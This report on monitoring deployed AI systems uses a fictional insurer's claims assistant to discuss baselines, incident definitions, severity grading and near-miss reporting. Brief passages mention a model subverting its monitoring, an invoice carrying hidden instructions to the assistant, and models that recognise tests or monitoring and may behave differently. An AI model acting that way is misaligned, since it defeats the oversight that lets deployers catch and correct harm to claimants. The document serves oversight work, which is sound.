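# Monitoring AI systems after launch: incidents, near misses and the thresholds for restricting or retraining them

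## What monitoring after launch has to decide

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system after an organisation has put it into at least partial operation. It includes checking a sample of outputs for errors, timing responses, reading complaints and watching for attacks. Organisations monitor to decide whether a run of bad outputs reflects chance or a decline in performance, whether an error has hurt anyone, and whether to leave the system running, restrict what it may do, return to an earlier version, retrain it or switch it off.

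Two parties usually share this work. The provider develops or supplies the system, and the deployer uses it. A bank that builds its own fraud detector is both. A hospital that buys a scheduling tool is only a deployer, and it depends on the provider for much of what it needs to know about the tool.

### The claims assistant

In a fictional example, an insurer (the deployer) buys an assistant from a software company (the provider). The assistant, built on a large language model, reads the file on each claim and drafts a decision to pay, pay in part or refuse. It handles 10,000 claims a week. It gives each draft a confidence score between 0 and 1, which should be higher when the draft is more likely to be right. Claims handlers can change a draft before they issue the decision.

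At launch, 2% of the drafts are wrong, or 200 a week. The insurer finds this acceptable, so 2% becomes its baseline. A baseline is the level of performance or harm that an organisation measures under conditions it judges acceptable and then uses as a comparison for later measurements.

To call a draft wrong, someone must know the right answer for that case, which statisticians call the ground truth. Each week auditors draw 500 claims at random and decide them again from the file. At a 2% error rate they should find about 10 wrong drafts, give or take a few by chance. The audit misses the other 190 or so wrong drafts from that week. Some are discovered months later, when a claimant appeals, but others are never found, especially overpayments, because a claimant who receives too much has little reason to complain.

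Suppose that one week the auditors find 17. The assistant may have got worse, a hailstorm may have brought in a kind of claim that it always handled badly, the auditors may have become stricter, or the sample may have been unlucky. The insurer has to choose between these explanations and act on its choice while another 10,000 claims come in.

### What tests before launch leave open

The insurer will have tested the assistant on old claims before buying it. That test is useful but leaves several questions open, the first being how consistent the assistant is. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same file can produce a correct draft one day and a wrong one the next. A test that runs each case once cannot distinguish the cases a model always gets right from those it gets right most of the time.

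In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and their colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of single tries that are right. The researchers added a stricter score, the chance that a model is right every time if it answers each of the four variants in a family four times.

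A model's average single-try score can be much higher than its score for getting everything right. Suppose a model answers one variant in a family of four correctly on five of six tries, a single-try score of 83%. Only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those tries leave out the wrong one, so the chance that four tries drawn at random are all right is one third. If the model never misses the other three variants, its average single-try score for the family is 96%, but its score for getting everything right is still 33%.

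The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter score, which requires all sixteen tries to be right. Small differences between models also grew on the stricter score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter score.

The pattern of failures matters as much as their number. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered a question correctly on all sixteen tries about 70% of the time, but it actually did so 92.4% of the time, because most of its failures were on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it failed only sometimes.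 A test before launch will catch a consistent failure if it includes that case, but it can easily miss an intermittent one. Success on a similar case is also weak evidence that a model is reliable, since among the twelve best models, most question families with any failure had it on just one of the four variants.

These percentages are not error rates for office work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed and posed them one at a time, without tools. But errors also compound in office work. If the claims assistant must read ten documents per claim and reads each correctly 99.5% of the time, it gets all ten right on about 95% of claims, assuming the errors are independent. The kind of error is also relevant, because mistakes of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers in the study, and claim files contain many photographs and scanned invoices.

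A system's performance can also be affected by drift, which is change over time in the data it receives or in the relation between its inputs and the right answers. The hailstorm is an example of the first kind. An example of the second is the insurer rewriting its policy on storm damage, so that the same file calls for a different decision. *Manage*, an online playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "drift" more loosely, for any shift in a deployed system's performance or trustworthiness. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates drift from changes the provider makes to the model. The insurer needs to know whether it is facing drift or a changed model, since the remedies differ.

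People also find uses that nobody tested. A handler may start asking the assistant to answer complaints, or to summarise medical reports for injury claims. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests before launch look for the failures their designers anticipated. These tests do not cover unplanned uses or deliberate attacks.

The last difficulty is that some models can tell when they are being tested. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by NIST staff, treats this as a reason to suspect, though not proof, that such models behave differently in real use. Measuring real work avoids only part of this problem, because a model that can recognise a test might also recognise when it is being monitored.

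There is a related security argument for continued monitoring. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their systems. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

### NIST's catalogue of problems

NIST AI 800-4, a review by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026, is the institute's main work on monitoring deployed systems. It came out of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It defines monitoring broadly, as "any type of measurement, potentially 'continuous'", once a system is at least partly in operation. The measurement has to concern the system itself and the components it directly interacts with, so surveys of how many firms use AI do not count. Rao and colleagues wrote mainly with generative AI in mind.

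They sort monitoring into six categories. The middle column lists their examples, and the right column applies the categories to the claims assistant.

| Category and its question | Example from NIST | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does the system still work as intended? | Detecting that a model has become stale | The share of wrong drafts in the weekly audit |
| Operational: is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Speed on given hardware, and downtime | Drafts that arrive late after a server fault |
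| Human factors: is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | How well people and the system perform together over time | Handlers who approve drafts without opening the file |
| Security: is the system safe from attack and misuse? | A model that tries to subvert its monitoring | An invoice with hidden instructions to the assistant |
| Compliance: does the system follow laws and directives? | Use within the model company's acceptable-use policy | Refusal letters that lack a reason the law requires |
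| Large-scale impacts: does the system promote human flourishing? | Side effects that monitoring at the system would miss | Policyholders who give up on valid claims |

The categories overlap, as the paper acknowledges. When a handler approves a wrong draft without checking it properly, the error involves both human factors and functionality. The list is still a useful check for an insurer that audits drafts carefully but measures nothing else.

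The material came from three online workshops in April and May 2025 and from 87 papers, none later than June 2025. One workshop had 33 attendees from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts from universities, industry and civil society, and the largest, held with the NIST AI Consortium, had 157. These figures add up to 216, although the published total is "over 250". Staff took notes but made no recordings, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. This method is good for identifying what practitioners struggle with, but it can't show how common each difficulty is across the organisations that run AI systems, or which monitoring techniques work.

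Three of the difficulties apply directly to the insurer's bad week. Attendees asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. They also reported a lack of good ground truth. Rao and colleagues cite a digital health paper by Dolin and others, which found that the right answers for cases in live use are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". One attendee said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

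Each of these gaps makes the others worse. Without ground truth the insurer could not count wrong drafts, without a baseline it would have nothing to compare the 17 with, and without a plan it would not act on the number. The fictional insurer is better placed than many real deployers, because it pays people to decide 500 claims a week a second time. Several attendees said the cost of thorough monitoring was itself an obstacle.

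NIST AI 800-4 catalogues problems. It sets no thresholds and gives no guidance on what an organisation should do when a measurement looks bad. It covers incident monitoring only briefly because, as a footnote explains, the method applies across all six categories and has a large literature of its own.

### What the AI Risk Management Framework asks for

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF 1.0), published in January 2023, groups its voluntary recommendations for organisations under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Measure, the framework recommends testing AI systems before deployment and "regularly while in operation".

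Under Govern, an organisation should plan its monitoring and periodic reviews, set how often the reviews take place, and write down who is responsible for what. It should have practices for identifying incidents and sharing information about them, a procedure for retiring systems safely, and contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems or data. These contingency plans are directly relevant to an insurer that bought its assistant. Under Map, the organisation should determine and document its risk tolerance, which is how much risk it will accept.

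Entry 4.1 under Manage is the closest to daily monitoring. NIST's wording, reproduced in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, calls for monitoring plans that include ways to collect and evaluate input from users, appeal and override the system's output, respond to and recover from incidents, and decommission the system. In the playbook, NIST adds that organisations should respond to emerging risks "according to established protocols and metrics", and suggests they record who will maintain, monitor and update a system once it is in use.

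These entries are sensible but include no numerical limit, so the insurer could follow every one and set its limit at 3% wrong drafts or at 10%. NIST leaves the limit to the organisation's own risk tolerance, with good reason, since wrongly refusing medical claims is more serious than making small underpayments, even at the same 3% error rate. But the insurer therefore cannot use the framework to settle an internal argument about whether 17 is too many.

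NIST is also revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to a notice in the online edition. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those removals would not affect the monitoring entries.

### From signal to lesson, and who holds each step

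Monitoring starts with a signal, such as an audit count or a complaint. Someone works out what happened and classifies the event, mainly by whether it harmed anyone. The organisation then compares the event, or the error rate it belongs to, with a threshold it set in advance. If the threshold is crossed, a named person must act. Afterwards, an investigation should produce a lesson that changes the system, its tests or the threshold.

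Suppose a claimant complains to her insurer that it refused her flood claim by citing an exclusion her policy does not contain. The provider will not learn of the complaint unless the insurer passes it on. Such complaints are an important addition to automated checks. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

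Classifying the event is also mainly the insurer's job, since it holds the policy and can see whether the claimant went without money she was owed. But it cannot see whether the assistant invented exclusions at other insurers that month. Only the provider could notice that, and only if its other customers report such cases too. Sidhu and colleagues point out more generally that the signs of an incident are often scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and application developers, so no single organisation sees them all.

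The insurer sets its own threshold for wrong refusals. The provider may have another for faults across all its customers, and either can be crossed without the other. The insurer can send every flood claim to a human handler that same afternoon, but it cannot retrain the model or restore last month's version of the model unless the contract gives it more control. The provider can do both, but it may not know that the flood claims have gone wrong.

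Learning from an incident requires both the insurer's claim file and the provider's log of what it changed and when. One obstacle Rao and colleagues collected is that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Commercial interest can also be an obstacle, and attendees saw little incentive for anyone to report incidents.

"If anything is found, who can act on it?" one attendee asked in 2025. NIST has since taken up the question but has not answered it. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, the slides for a workshop in May 2026, describes plans for two sets of guidance, one on cyberattacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction, with the second paying particular attention to national security and public safety. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November in which "SI" stands for super intelligence, still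 lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work. For now the insurer and the software company have to settle in their contract how much warning the provider gives before it changes the model, how long it keeps the old version available, who may read which logs, and whom the insurer can call when the audit finds 17.

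## Defining an incident and grading its severity

The 17 wrong drafts the auditors found are errors, but an error is an incident only if it contributed to harm. Some of the 17 may have cost claimants money, and others may never have reached a claimant. The insurer needs a written rule for distinguishing incidents from other errors that a busy handler can apply in a few minutes.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, so the insurer has no agreed rule to copy. Four organisations have published definitions, which differ enough to produce quite different records of the same week's events.

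### Four published definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss as harm to property. Events that "could plausibly lead to" such harm, including near misses, are hazards.

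The AI Incident Database is a public archive of news reports and other documents about AI harms. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played an important part. It uses "issue" for a harm that has not yet occurred or come to light.

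The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a similar collection. Its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". The event must also be a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that causes or could cause harm.

*Summary of Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines AI harm as actual or potential harm to an entity, with a direct link to an AI system.

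### What each choice leaves out

An insurer that adopted the OECD's definition of an incident but didn't also record hazards would keep no record of the bad refusals its handlers caught in time, even though these warn of problems before anyone is hurt. CSET's wording, by contrast, includes potential harm, so nearly all of the 200 wrong drafts in an ordinary week could qualify, and the total would be a poor measure of how many people were hurt. Atherton and McGregor take a middle course, counting near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. Near harm therefore includes a case where a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not one where the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

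The definitions also differ on proof. The AI Incident Database records allegations without establishing whether they are true, which is sensible for an archive that depends on other people's reporting. The insurer has the claim file and can check most allegations, but checking takes weeks. If it counts only confirmed incidents, the latest month will always look better than it was, especially when investigations are slow. Counting every allegation would include complaints from people whose claims it was right to refuse. The simplest remedy is to open a record when the complaint arrives and mark it as alleged, confirmed or rejected.

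Publicity is a poor test of what counts as an incident inside a company, because most wrong claim decisions never become public. AIAAIC can reasonably require that an event become public because it collects controversies. The word "sudden" is also a problem, because it would exclude a slow decline in accuracy.

Definitions of an incident are hardest to reconcile on how much the AI must have contributed to the harm. The OECD's standard is the loosest because the AI may contribute "directly or indirectly". Atherton and McGregor use a but-for test, which excludes harm that would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. CSET requires a direct link but doesn't exclude cases where a person also made a mistake. For example, CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) includes harms that followed when human reviewers failed to catch an error.

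Suppose a policy has a badly worded clause, and most handlers would have refused the same claim without the assistant. The assistant is then not a cause under the but-for test, but the event still counts as an incident under the OECD's definition because the assistant's use led to the harm. The looser standard is better for the insurer, because an assistant that shares a common human mistake will repeat it across thousands of claims. The insurer can record the event whatever the but-for result is, and include that result in the record.

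### A definition that staff can apply

The claims office might define an incident as an event, or a series of events with one cause, in which something the assistant produced, did or failed to do contributed to actual harm to a person or organisation. Near misses go in a separate list. Laws define narrower categories, such as the "serious incident" in the EU AI Act, so many events that belong in the insurer's records will not have to be reported to an authority.

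A definition also needs tests that staff can apply with the information they have. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, criticise legal phrases such as "serious harm to a person's health" because they give developers no measurable point at which harm becomes serious. They prefer the approach in DORA, the EU's rules on IT failures at financial firms, which use figures such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption. The insurer's thresholds would be much lower, but a claims handler should likewise be able to check them using the claim file.

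The handler first asks whether an AI system was involved. Atherton and McGregor use "system" broadly, to include the data, interfaces, operators and workflow around a model. They would still exclude a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme if ordinary access controls failed and no AI component caused the exposure.

Next comes contribution. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, provide a list of six possible links between a system and an incident, and a reporter can tick more than one:

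- The system was the direct cause.
- It was a contributing factor.
- It failed to act on something it should have detected.
- People relied on it too much, or deliberately misused it.
- A developer, operator or user made a mistake.
- The system worked as intended but broke the law.

The list helps because staff tend to think only of the direct cause. If the assistant overlooks a forged invoice, that is a failure to act, and if a handler approves a bad refusal without reading it, that is overreliance.

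The handler then asks whether there was harm. Atherton and McGregor look for an adverse consequence that matters beyond the malfunction itself, so annoyance is not enough. The consequence need not be disastrous, and an unjustified account suspension can qualify. In the claims office, a late payment would count, but a clumsy sentence in a letter would not.

The record should also identify who was harmed. The OECD counts harm to a person, a group, an organisation or a whole society, so an overpayment is an incident because it harms the insurer. Incidents that harm the insurer should be recorded separately, because combining them with the rest will hide changes in harm to claimants. The same error can also hurt some people more than others. A three-week delay may be trivial for a household with savings and disastrous for one living in a motel after a fire. Gomez and colleagues point out that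 existing severity scales make no adjustment for this, and propose adding one.

At each of these steps "unknown" should be an acceptable answer. Otherwise staff will guess, or delay the record until they are sure.

### A five-level severity scale

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the harm AI might do by 2030. It gave them a severity scale with five levels and ten kinds of harm, adapted from CSET's framework and a scale by the researcher Simon Mylius. Four of the ten are most relevant to an insurer.

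| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Differential treatment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or noticeable bias | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
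| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Over 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Total surveillance, or global loss of privacy |

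The gap between $10 billion and $100 billion is in the original. A pilot test showed that $10 billion was too low a floor for a catastrophe, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion but did not change level 4.

Saeri and colleagues built their scale to compare risks to whole societies, so it is far too coarse for single claims. On that scale, a family that goes without $9,000 for a new roof has suffered a "negligible" loss. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a study of language models' safety for real users, has a seven-level scale for harm to one person, which fits such cases better. Level 2 is a small, easily reversible loss. Level 4 is substantial financial strain or credit damage from which the person can recover, level 6 includes bankruptcy and foreclosure, and level 7 includes death and complete financial ruin. The family might be at level 4. The insurer could record both grades, one for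 the total damage and one for the worst-affected person.

Reversibility needs its own entry, because the personal scale combines it with severity and the five-level scale mentions it only for environmental damage. Perset and Aranda list it as a separate dimension of harm. Gomez and colleagues break it into four questions: can anyone contain the harm, regain control of the system, restore its technical state, and restore the situation in society? The insurer's engineers might manage the first three in an afternoon. The fourth, applied to one household, is harder because the insurer can pay the money it owes, with interest, but can't give back a home the family lost in the meantime.

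The levels also don't mean the same thing across columns. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, uses a language model to grade events in the AI Incident Database and claims no equivalence between categories. A level 2 privacy breach is therefore not "as bad as" a level 2 financial loss, and nobody should add or average the two. Grading is also somewhat unreliable. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a grade one or two points away from the one a human would give, more often where the criteria were qualitative. On a five-level scale, two points separate minor from severe. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies a later version of the method, reports agreement with expert consensus about as good as that between two experts. This is reassuring about the tool, but experts also disagree with each other. The insurer should have a second person grade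 anything above the lowest level and write down the reason.

A more basic weakness is that none of the ten kinds of harm is psychological. Gomez and colleagues tested a similar scale on ten cases, including OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk signs for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That case reached level 3 in several categories but no higher in any, and the scale had no way to combine them. MIT's tracker now has 13 categories, including psychological harm. The insurer could add a column for it too, but would need signs that staff can observe, such as a claimant telling a handler that she has seen a doctor about the stress. A new column would not solve the problem of harm spread thinly over many people. If 5,000 claimants each wait two extra days for a decision, each delay is still level 1.

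### One incident or thousands

Suppose a new version of the assistant misreads one exclusion and wrongly refuses 40 flood claims a week, worth an average of $6,000 each, for six weeks. The insurer can count this in at least three ways.

| Unit of counting | Number of incidents | Loss per incident | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claimant | 240 | $6,000 | 1 |
| Each week | 6 | $240,000 | 2 |
| Each fault | 1 | $1.44 million | 3 |

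All three counts are accurate. But if the insurer counts claimants in one quarter and faults in the next, its total could fall from 240 to 1 without any improvement. If it counts by claimant and escalates only incidents at level 2 or above, nobody senior will hear about the fault.

Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an open problem, and existing practice is mixed. Atherton and McGregor put all the reports about one event into a single database record. They call a separate event a "variant" if it involves the same system and has a similar cause and similar harm. For a coordinated campaign, they allow one record for the whole and others for the parts that are useful to find on their own. The number of records is therefore a poor measure of harm. Hoffmann notes that the roughly 1,200 records in the database as of late 2025 cover a larger number of harmful events, because some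 records combine several.

DORA requires financial firms to group related IT incidents that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. Their example is the sexual deepfakes that users made with the Grok chatbot, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might rate level 2 or 3, but they put the whole pattern at 4 or 5. The exact grade is doubtful, because their category-by-category scoring of the same case went no higher than level 3. Grouping is still justified, since reviewing images one at a time would not reveal the size of the problem.

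The insurer can avoid choosing by keeping one main record for each fault, with a linked entry for each person harmed. It grades the main record on the total and each entry on the personal scale, and it always publishes the number of faults alongside the number of people. Early on it will not know that 40 refusals have a common cause, so it will have to open a separate record for each and link them later. It should keep the original entries, because merging records can also easily make a bad quarter look better.

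Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that have no distinct beginning or end. The insurer already has one, because at its 2% baseline the assistant produces 200 wrong drafts every week. Any that reach a claimant and cost her money are incidents under the definition above, but if each led to a full investigation, staff would soon stop taking investigations seriously. Gomez and colleagues propose that organisations escalate such harm when its rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. The insurer still has to compensate each claimant it finds was harmed, even if the rate has not changed.

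### Sorting by harm and sorting by cause

A taxonomy can classify incidents by the harm people suffered, as the columns of the severity scale do, or by what caused it. Hoffmann derived six causes, which she calls mechanisms, from more than 200 records in the AI Incident Database and then checked them on a random sample of 200. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where deploying a system in a particular setting has harmful side effects.

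The same harm can have different causes. The assistant may wrongly refuse a claim because it misread the policy, which is an AI failure. A handler may then approve the refusal without opening the file, which adds a failure of oversight. Or the assistant may refuse people who don't own a smartphone because it correctly follows the insurer's instruction to require digital photographs. That is integration harm, and a more accurate model wouldn't fix it. One cause can also produce several harms. If the assistant confuses two files, it may underpay one claimant and disclose the other's medical history.

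The insurer therefore needs both the harm category, which determines whom it must compensate or notify, and the cause, which determines what to repair. The harm category is usually clear within a day, but the cause may take weeks to establish. Sidhu and colleagues describe a taxonomy of causes called Goals, Methods, and Failures, in which each label is either "known" or "potential". The insurer could borrow this distinction so that nobody mistakes an early guess for a finding. It should also let staff choose more than one cause, since Hoffmann warns that several mechanisms can operate at once.

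An organization that borrows a set of categories should check that they suit its purpose. Mylius found that MIT's widely used list of seven risk domains classifies types of risk and has no specific category for physical injury or financial loss, although Sidhu and colleagues describe it as harm-oriented. He therefore added a harm scale to his tool. An insurer that used only the MIT list would have no specific category for financial loss, the harm it causes most often.

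### Five events at the claims office

The table applies the OECD's definitions and the AI Incident Database's rules to five events. The last column gives the insurer's own decision, with a grade from the five-level scale.

| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database | Insurer's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant receives a wrongly refused $8,000 eleven weeks late | Incident | Incident | Incident, level 1 |
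| A decision letter includes another policyholder's medical record | Incident | Incident | Incident, level 2 |
| A handler corrects a wrong refusal before it goes out | Hazard | Usually an issue or a product error | Near miss |
| The assistant is down for six hours, and staff decide the urgent claims by hand | Neither | Outside its scope | Service fault |
| Wrong decisions rise from 2% to 5% among claimants who file in a second language | Incident | Issue, for now | Incident, provisionally level 2 |

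The late payment was for the flood claim that the insurer had refused by citing an exclusion the policy did not contain. The money eventually arrived, so the main loss was reversible, but the claimant had put the repairs on a credit card and paid interest. The harm to her might be level 3 or 4 on the personal scale.

The leaked record affects one person and costs nobody any money, but it has a higher grade than the late payment because any breach of identifiable data starts at level 2. The breach is also irreversible, since the stranger who opened the letter has read it. It counts as an AI incident because the assistant put the wrong page in the letter. If an employee had left the folder open to the public, it would be an ordinary data breach under Atherton and McGregor's rule, not an AI incident.

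The definitions treat the draft that the handler caught differently. Under the OECD's definition it is a near miss and therefore a hazard. CSET's wording would include it as potential harm. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude a private draft that someone corrects before use. Their rule on safeguards also supports excluding it, because they treat operators and workflow as part of the system, and the handler's check worked as designed. Excluding such drafts is reasonable for a public archive, which would otherwise fill up with them. The insurer has more reason to record the event, because it needs to know how often it depends on the handler.

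The outage harmed nobody, and Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to treat scale as a substitute for harm. The classification would have been different if a family had missed an emergency payment for a hotel room that night. It might also have been different at a very large insurer, because the OECD's definition covers disruption to critical infrastructure, and Perset and colleagues include financial services among critical functions.

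The two definitions differ most seriously on the rise in errors for one group. The OECD's phrase "series of events" covers it as soon as the errors have harmed people. Atherton and McGregor treat a statistical disparity as an issue until someone can identify the underlying events. If the group files 800 claims a week, the rise means 40 wrong decisions instead of 16. A random audit of 500 claims would include about 40 from the group and find roughly one extra error, so the insurer would probably notice the pattern only after combining several weeks of audits. It could then estimate the error rate but name only a few of the people affected. Because it has the files, however, it can reassess the group's recent claims, then find and pay the people it wrongly refused. After that, the event is an incident under both definitions.

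## Recognising near misses and false-confidence events

When a handler corrects an AI assistant's wrong refusal of a claim before it goes out, the claimant never learns of the error, but the insurer logs a near miss. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by chance or because something caught it. Near misses can expose a weakness before it hurts anyone. Some wrong outputs are harder to catch because the assistant presents them as certain or complete.

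### What to record about a near miss

A useful record covers what failed, what stopped the failure from doing harm, and how bad the outcome could have been. Three near misses at the claims office might look like this:

| What failed | What stopped it | Worst credible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses a $6,000 flood claim under an exclusion the policy lacks | The handler opens the policy and finds no such clause | A household cannot pay for repairs |
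| The assistant reads $9,000 as $900,000 | The payment system demands a second signature above $50,000 | The insurer overpays by $891,000 and recovers only part of it |
| The assistant attaches another claimant's medical report to a letter | The addressee has moved, and the envelope comes back unopened | A stranger reads the report |

The payment limit worked as designed, so the insurer should keep it. The returned envelope was luck, and the next such letter will probably arrive. The handler's check is harder to judge. It is a safeguard if office procedure requires handlers to open the policy before refusing a claim, but if she only happened to remember this policy, another handler may approve the same draft.

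Aviation has a method for grading what might have happened. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets the rules for investigations in *Annex 13* (2024) to its founding convention. Under its guidance, investigators ask whether the incident could credibly have become an accident, then assess the defences that had not already failed. The protection was effective if several more defences would have had to fail, and limited if few or none remained. By this test the returned envelope is the most worrying of the three events, although it involves no money.

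An incident's potential harm can be much greater than its actual harm. In one of the ten cases that Gomez and colleagues used to test their escalation rules, a platform for AI agents had exposed a database. They graded the actual harm at 2 to 3 on a five-level scale, and the potential harm at 4 to 5 if someone had exploited the flaw. Their severity rule, which starts at level 4, would have missed the case. A separate near-miss rule caught it, because that rule covers narrowly averted incidents that reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries. But the same set of rules discarded an alleged ricin plot that Gomez and colleagues also classed as a near miss, so adding such a rule does not guarantee that every near miss gets attention.

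Gomez and colleagues also point out that a developer may see a dangerous output but not what happened next, and so may be unable to tell a near miss from an incident.

### How aviation and banking use near misses

ICAO defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, and adds that the difference between it and an accident "lies only in the result". A near collision between aircraft can therefore prompt the same kind of investigation as a collision. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and employers can still pursue blame separately.

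A crash in 1974 shows why warnings about near misses should reach everyone who faces the same risk. On 1 December of that year, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an approach clearance near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

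The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a voluntary reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a neutral third party. NASA removes identifying details from the reports. The FAA waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and has had a clean record for the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

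A claims handler has similar reasons to keep quiet. If she reports that she almost approved a bad refusal, her manager may hold it against her, and filling in the form takes time when her employer probably measures her speed. The insurer could send reports to someone outside her line of management and promise not to use them in appraisals, except in cases of deliberate misconduct. It would also need a way to send the technical details to the provider, so that other insurers hear about the fault in time.

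Banks use near misses mainly to manage risk. *Revisions to the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2021), published by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, includes near misses alongside actual losses in event data. For example, a payment that goes to the wrong account and comes back the same day reveals a weak control even though the bank lost nothing. The committee's formula for the capital a bank must hold normally includes only losses of €20,000 or more, so a near miss without a loss does not directly change the capital figure.

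This separation suits the insurer too, because it can learn from potential losses without counting them as actual harm. Banks also sort events into standard categories, such as external fraud or system failure. Gomez and colleagues argue that banks could monitor losses against a tolerance only once institutions had agreed on such categories and reported them consistently. The insurer should likewise keep its near-miss categories fixed from quarter to quarter.

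### Why a count of near misses is hard to interpret

The number of near-miss reports depends on how many near misses happen and what share of them people report. Suppose the claims office has 120 near misses a week and handlers report a third of them, or 40. After a training course, near misses fall to 100 a week, but handlers now report 60% of them. Reports rise from 40 to 60 even though the office has become safer. A manager who had promised the board fewer near misses would appear to have failed, and the easiest way to lower the count would be to discourage reporting.

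NASA warns users of its database that the number of reports on a topic cannot show how common the problem is, because reporting is voluntary. The number gives at most a lower bound.

Another objection is that frequent minor events may have little to do with rare disasters. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), the insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety programmes were based on the idea that reducing small accidents would therefore prevent large ones too. But Heinrich's ratio described accidents of the same kind, so it gives no reason to expect that preventing cut fingers will also prevent explosions.

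BP's refinery at Texas City exploded in March 2005, killing 15 people. In 2007, a panel led by former secretary of state James Baker reported on BP's US refineries and found that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from an overfilled tower of flammable liquid. Similarly, handlers in the claims office might correct hundreds of small arithmetic errors a month without learning anything about whether the assistant could send thousands of medical records to the wrong people.

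The insurer should keep collecting near misses despite both objections, but it should not use the raw count as a safety score. It can estimate how many near misses go unreported by comparing the log with its random audit. Suppose that handlers had already corrected 6 of the 17 wrong drafts in the bad week's audit of 500 claims. That rate implies about 120 near misses in 10,000 claims, so if the log has 40, handlers are reporting roughly a third. The estimate is very rough, since finding 6 in the audit is consistent with about 44 to 260 near misses across the office, but several weeks of audits would narrow the range.

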